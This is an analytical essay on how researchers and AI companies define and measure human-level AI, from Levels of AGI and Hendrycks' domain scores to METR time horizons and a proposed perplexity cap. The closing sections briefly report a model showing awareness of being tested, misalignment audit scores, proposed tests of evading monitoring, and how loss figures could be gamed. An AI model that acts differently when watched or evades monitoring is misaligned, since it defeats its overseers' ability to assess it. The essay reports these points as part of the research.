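In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with a grid called Levels of AGI, which classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and performance. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults to be "Competent", the 90th to be "Expert" and the 99th to be "Virtuoso", and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of Virtuoso Narrow AI and notes that the general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scheme.

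Scientific American points out that the grid does not specify the tasks, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human skill that the percentiles refer to. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object to treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it. The phrase "skilled adults" also causes a problem. If it means people with the skill a task needs, the comparison group changes with the task, from translators to programmers to accountants, and hardly any individual would reach the Competent level across most tasks.

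Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, fill some of these gaps. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Examiners would test an AI system on each faculty with tasks it had not seen before. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people that it outperforms.

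This human baseline is definite, and narrower than the whole world population that Romero and colleagues use. But the tests for it do not all exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the blog post that accompanied the paper, announced a $200,000 contest to build tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where tests were scarcest. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems.

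One of these systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. That sounds like a description of an average human, but few humans would fit it. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent of one another, the share above the median on all ten would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Human abilities are correlated, so the true share of people above the median on all ten faculties would be higher than if the abilities were independent. If scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 1 in 11. It could reach one half only if the same people were above the median on everything. In the paper's most demanding case, the 99th percentile on all ten, even perfect correlation would leave 1 person in 100.

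Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that rule, most of the people in the sample have significant weaknesses too. The rule makes more sense for a system meant to stand in for many different people than as a definition of human-level intelligence. The size of the shortfall also matters, since a person at the 45th percentile for memory gets by perfectly well. An AI system might be far worse, and percentiles cannot show how much worse, because a system slightly below the weakest person in the sample and a system with no memory would both score zero.

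### Ten domains and an average

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure these abilities by adapting tests that psychologists give to people.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many different tests and used factor analysis to see which results rose and fell together. The theory arranges their findings in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version and notes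 that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. They use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
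| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues score only these two models, which newer ones have long since replaced. The table now illustrates the method better than it describes current AI.

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would total 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% in every domain. The second system would be slightly worse than an educated adult at everything. The first would start each working day with no memory of what it had learned on the previous ones, and its skill in mathematics would not make up for that. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make the same criticism of averages in general, since a system that fails only the easy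 tasks can get the same mark as one that fails only the hardest.

Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, so neither of these systems would qualify. People misread the score when they take 57% to mean slightly more than halfway to AGI, because the last 10 points could be the hardest to gain, or a single advance in memory could supply them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to make weak domains count for more. He replaces the ordinary average of the domain scores s₁ to s₁₀ with

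((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On his figures, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

The new scores are better at exposing a missing ability, but they also depend on arbitrary choices. Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001 to keep the formula working. If he had used 0.001, which would still mean practically no memory, GPT-5's geometric mean would have doubled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rightly traces the problem to the adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark, which people who study AI chose recently. Psychologists developed the underlying theory of human abilities without AI in mind, so nobody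 could have rigged it for or against a model.

### Jagged abilities

Uneven profiles like GPT-5's are now called "jagged". In 2023, Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation and management, and his colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between the tasks that AI can do and those it cannot. In their experiment, management consultants who used GPT-4 did better than those without it on tasks inside the frontier and worse on a task chosen to lie outside it, although the tasks seemed about equally hard. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet answer wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger.

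The contrast between AI's abilities in mathematics and memory is now starker. Language models have produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, as Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus acknowledge in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a paper that denies that AGI has arrived. Yet Burnell and colleagues noted in March 2026 that many systems learn only during training or within the material they are given. Such a system may solve an open problem and retain nothing from doing so, whereas a new office worker remembers the next day what a colleague explained. The scores of Hendrycks and colleagues capture the weakness in memory but not the full strength in mathematics, because their mathematics domain stops at calculus and a model that goes far beyond it still gets no more than 10%.

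A profile of abilities is jagged only in comparison with another profile. People recognise faces at a glance but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, which would seem odd to a mind that found both easy. Researchers have known since the 1980s that what is easy for people is often hard for machines and vice versa, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. The human comparison is still worth making because people decide what to entrust to an AI system by guessing from what it has already done, and they base those guesses on their experience of other people.

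Mitchell's criticism of human tests explains why those guesses fail. She says in Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also follow an unfamiliar argument and notice when a client has left something out. The exam doesn't test these skills directly. Like the IQ tests that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, it relies on a link between abilities that holds in people but may not hold in a machine. The machine may also have seen the questions during training.

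New questions solve the problem of memorised answers but don't address the rest of Mitchell's argument, for which Dhar and colleagues offer some evidence. They compared language models' results on Chollet's puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and found that models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily rated higher. This evidence is weak because popularity is a poor measure of competence. Burnell and colleagues concede Mitchell's larger point when they write that researchers have yet to establish how each of their ten faculties relates to real-world performance.

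### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answered yes. Their starting point is the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). They hold that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that people should judge machines as they judge one another, by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside them.

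They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best language models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third, which few people reach either.

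Much of the article answers objections. One objection is that models do not set their own goals. The article replies that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering correctly but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Another is that models have no bodies, to which the article replies that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. A third is that models need far more examples than children do. The article replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

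The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out, in a comment on Daily Nous, that Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies undermines their definition of general intelligence. They call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body, yet they define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. The alien might therefore be intelligent without having AGI in their sense. They could avoid the problem by excluding motor control from "cognitive tasks", as most current definitions do, but they would then have to admit that their standard is anthropocentric too, and that they are choosing which human abilities to count.

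Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to judging by behaviour alone. A table that listed a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as behaviour, but a weak one against a yardstick for what systems can do, since a table that did everything a person can do would be as useful as the person. Maudlin's other point, that evidence that a speaker is human changes what we can reasonably infer from their words, is harder to answer. Similarly, a shopper who knows that some of the fruit around may be wax should stop trusting a quick glance.

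Together with Mitchell's argument, this weakens the appeal to fairness. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide. But we know so much about what other people can do that a few minutes of sensible conversation with a stranger is strong evidence. The same conversation with a machine supports fewer conclusions, so asking for more evidence from the machine need not be prejudice.

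Marcus, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, makes the related objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, are different from flexibility in the real world. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, questions whether people have general intelligence. Gopnik told Scientific American that nothing has it, because abilities compete with one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

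Part of the disagreement comes from treating generality and parity with humans as the same thing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from general intelligence to "AGI" as if the two were equivalent. An earlier essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, claimed only that language models were general. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was general-purpose though much slower than today's computers. Generality is easy to accept for systems that can write, program, translate and prove theorems. But the claim that they can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is about a proportion, and a list of successes cannot establish it without a count of the tasks at which the same systems fail.

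## Milestones set by human work, and their alternatives

Forecasters and AI companies usually compare AI with workers rather than try to count every cognitive task, because employers have already divided work into jobs, put a price on it and learned to notice when someone does it badly. The comparison also suits their main aim of predicting when machines could replace people. Wages and profits depend on that timing, as does the pace of AI progress if AI can replace the people who build it.

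OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify which year's work counts, though it sounds easier to measure than a match for the human mind. In 1800 most of the world's workers farmed, and tractors and harvesters now outperform people at much of what those workers did. Nobody calls these machines AGI, because people moved on to other work and the economy came to value that instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", since different people and companies define it differently.

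### The researcher survey of 2023

In 2023, AI Impacts, the project behind the case studies of chess and Go, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047 and full automation by 2116.

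A gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. They probably had harder cases in mind than people do when they read "every task".

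The dates are now outdated, since the respondents chose them before AI could do long software tasks on its own. But the answers still show how much wording matters. Two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates seven decades apart, so a forecast date for "human-level AI" means little without the exact question.

### Milestones based on a company's choices

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that AI counts as an Automated Coder if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Another milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating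 AI", is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and even he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

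Defining a milestone by whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI avoids having to weight a jagged system's strengths and weaknesses, because the company would do that itself. But the choice is between AI alone and people alone, and real companies use both. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 10 units of software without AI, the AI would produce 12 without engineers, and together they produce 40. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has an Automated Coder. Firing the engineers would still cut its output from 40 units to 12. A company can therefore reach the milestone well before it has a reason to replace people.

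### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress in hours of human work. In the method it published in March 2025, it first pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times the successful attempts. AI systems then try the same tasks several times each. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The curve has the form

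p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The left side is the odds of success. For a system with a horizon of one hour and a b of 1, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
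| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A one-hour horizon does not mean that the system runs for an hour or can replace a person for an hour. On this curve, a user who needed 99% reliability could give the system only tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less. Real systems' horizons also shrink a lot when users need more reliability. In 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 25 minutes at 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

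METR initially estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons*, its later estimate for recent models was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. An essay reposted by 53AI reports that METR measured a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

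METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the longer tasks are estimates, because timing enough experts on work that takes weeks would be slow and expensive. The human baseline therefore becomes less certain just as AI systems reach it.

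The choice of tasks also affects the result. The 2025 post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks, such as a web search, need little specialist knowledge, while the long ones, such as machine learning programming, need a lot. A model's longer horizon may therefore partly reflect more knowledge rather than a greater ability to keep going.

The choice of workers can matter even more. METR's testers were skilled but usually new to the code they worked on. In a small comparison in its 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Suppose a certain kind of bug takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor three hours, and an AI system fixes half of such bugs. Its horizon is 20 minutes based on the maintainer's time and three hours based on the contractor's.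 Both measurements are valid, but a company that wants to replace its maintainers should use the first.

A tenfold increase in task length also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so it is risky to read a steady exponential trend as steady progress. It is also unclear how long a horizon AI would need before it could replace anyone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one, measured at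 80% success. By August the group doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to it.

### An employer's standard

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's original tasks, but much paid work can't be checked this way. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, although newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

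Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI on this kind of work against the standard it expects of its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

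An average score of 82% is compatible with no passes, because every piece of work can still fall short of the pass mark. A mostly correct draft may save editors little time if they have to check the whole article for errors. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, which are serious faults in research. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, but they did not reach the other human level for that task. The two levels differed only in whom Epoch would have hired.

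The test is small, and a research group's work is unusual. Epoch also set the standard and graded the work by hand, so another employer might have accepted lower-quality work. Still, the test is closer to the decision an employer has to make than a time horizon is.

### Transformative AI and powerful AI

Some milestones don't require AI to match human workers. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could only discover drugs and materials might qualify if it discovered enough of them, while a perfect imitation of an average worker might not if it cost more to run than the worker's wages.

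The definition suits an organisation that cares about consequences, but it is a poor gauge of progress. People can recognise a revolution only once it is under way, and its timing depends on laws, prices and habits as well as on AI. Forecasters need something they can estimate earlier, and in practice they have returned to comparisons with humans. When Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI in 2020, she estimated how much computation would be needed to train it, using the human brain's computation as a main reference point.

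Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has all the tools of a remote worker, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks by itself. It would not need a body, and millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

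Nearly every item on this list relies on a comparison with people, and "Nobel Prize winner" has the same ambiguity as "human level" because it doesn't specify which ability counts. Language models have solved open problems in mathematics, yet the best ones cannot draft a short article to Epoch's standard, while laureates can usually do both. The list still improves on a single human level because it lists speed and copying separately. A system of ordinary ability that could work on a million problems at once would matter for reasons that a comparison with one worker leaves out.

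### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not involve human tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to agree on limits for their models based on perplexity and other measurements, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Under his proposal, companies would exceed a limit only when they understood their models and could monitor them well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their description of perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and notes that they did not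 name a first limit or anyone to enforce it.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures this loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc.

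This number doesn't show how far a model exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found that people predicted the next token worse than even small language models did. By that measure, AI passed human level years ago. People matter in Altman and Brockman's proposal mainly as supervisors, since the first threshold would depend on whether they can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible concern, but it requires a test of how well people can monitor models.

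Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He mainly objects that companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well, which can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. The table shows his figures as given in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Ability is measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

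| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so their losses are not comparable. Within OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability but not its maximum (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

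He also argues that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for good predictions of text. A limit that covered only pretraining might also push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, the larger Fable 5.2 scored lower for misaligned behaviour (2.67) than Claude Haiku 5.5 (3.19). Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested.

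In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's index still rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open weight models. Perplexity therefore fails as a measure of ability, but a limit based on it might still slow progress. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of ability after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

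### When the yardstick becomes a target

Kaplan's worry about gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Critics of human parity also worry that aiming at it changes what people build. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, the 2025 paper that collected rival definitions of AGI, argues that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement and lets researchers put off deciding what their systems are for. It recommends setting more goals, making them more specific, and including a wider range of people in choosing them.

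Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue against benchmarks that compare AI working alone with people working alone. They say these tests steer developers towards replacing workers and neglect skills that matter in a partner, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. They cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people also need to predict when it will be wrong.

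One reply is that companies want to save on wages, so they have a strong reason to automate work whatever researchers measure. Benchmarks probably have more influence on which tasks developers attempt first than on whether they try to replace people at all. Another reply is that some questions require testing AI alone. A regulator who wants to know whether a system could copy itself or run a cyberattack unaided learns little from how it performs with a helpful partner. Kulveit and colleagues accept solo tests as quick, cheap screening but object to treating them as the only tests worth running.

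Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with real software problems and comparing four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI live, and people working with AI in turns. Researchers would compare the quality and speed of the work, check whether people accepted the AI's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones, and test people's unaided skill before and after. The obvious objections are cost and the variety of human participants. They answer that researchers could share facilities, use simulated people for early rounds, and save full trials for systems close to release.

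Recruiting people to work without AI may be harder than expected. In a METR study published in February 2026, AI appeared to speed up programmers by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. Lifland and colleagues note that METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. As more people come to depend on AI, those still willing to work without it will become less typical. Tests of AI against people need these participants as much as tests of teams do.
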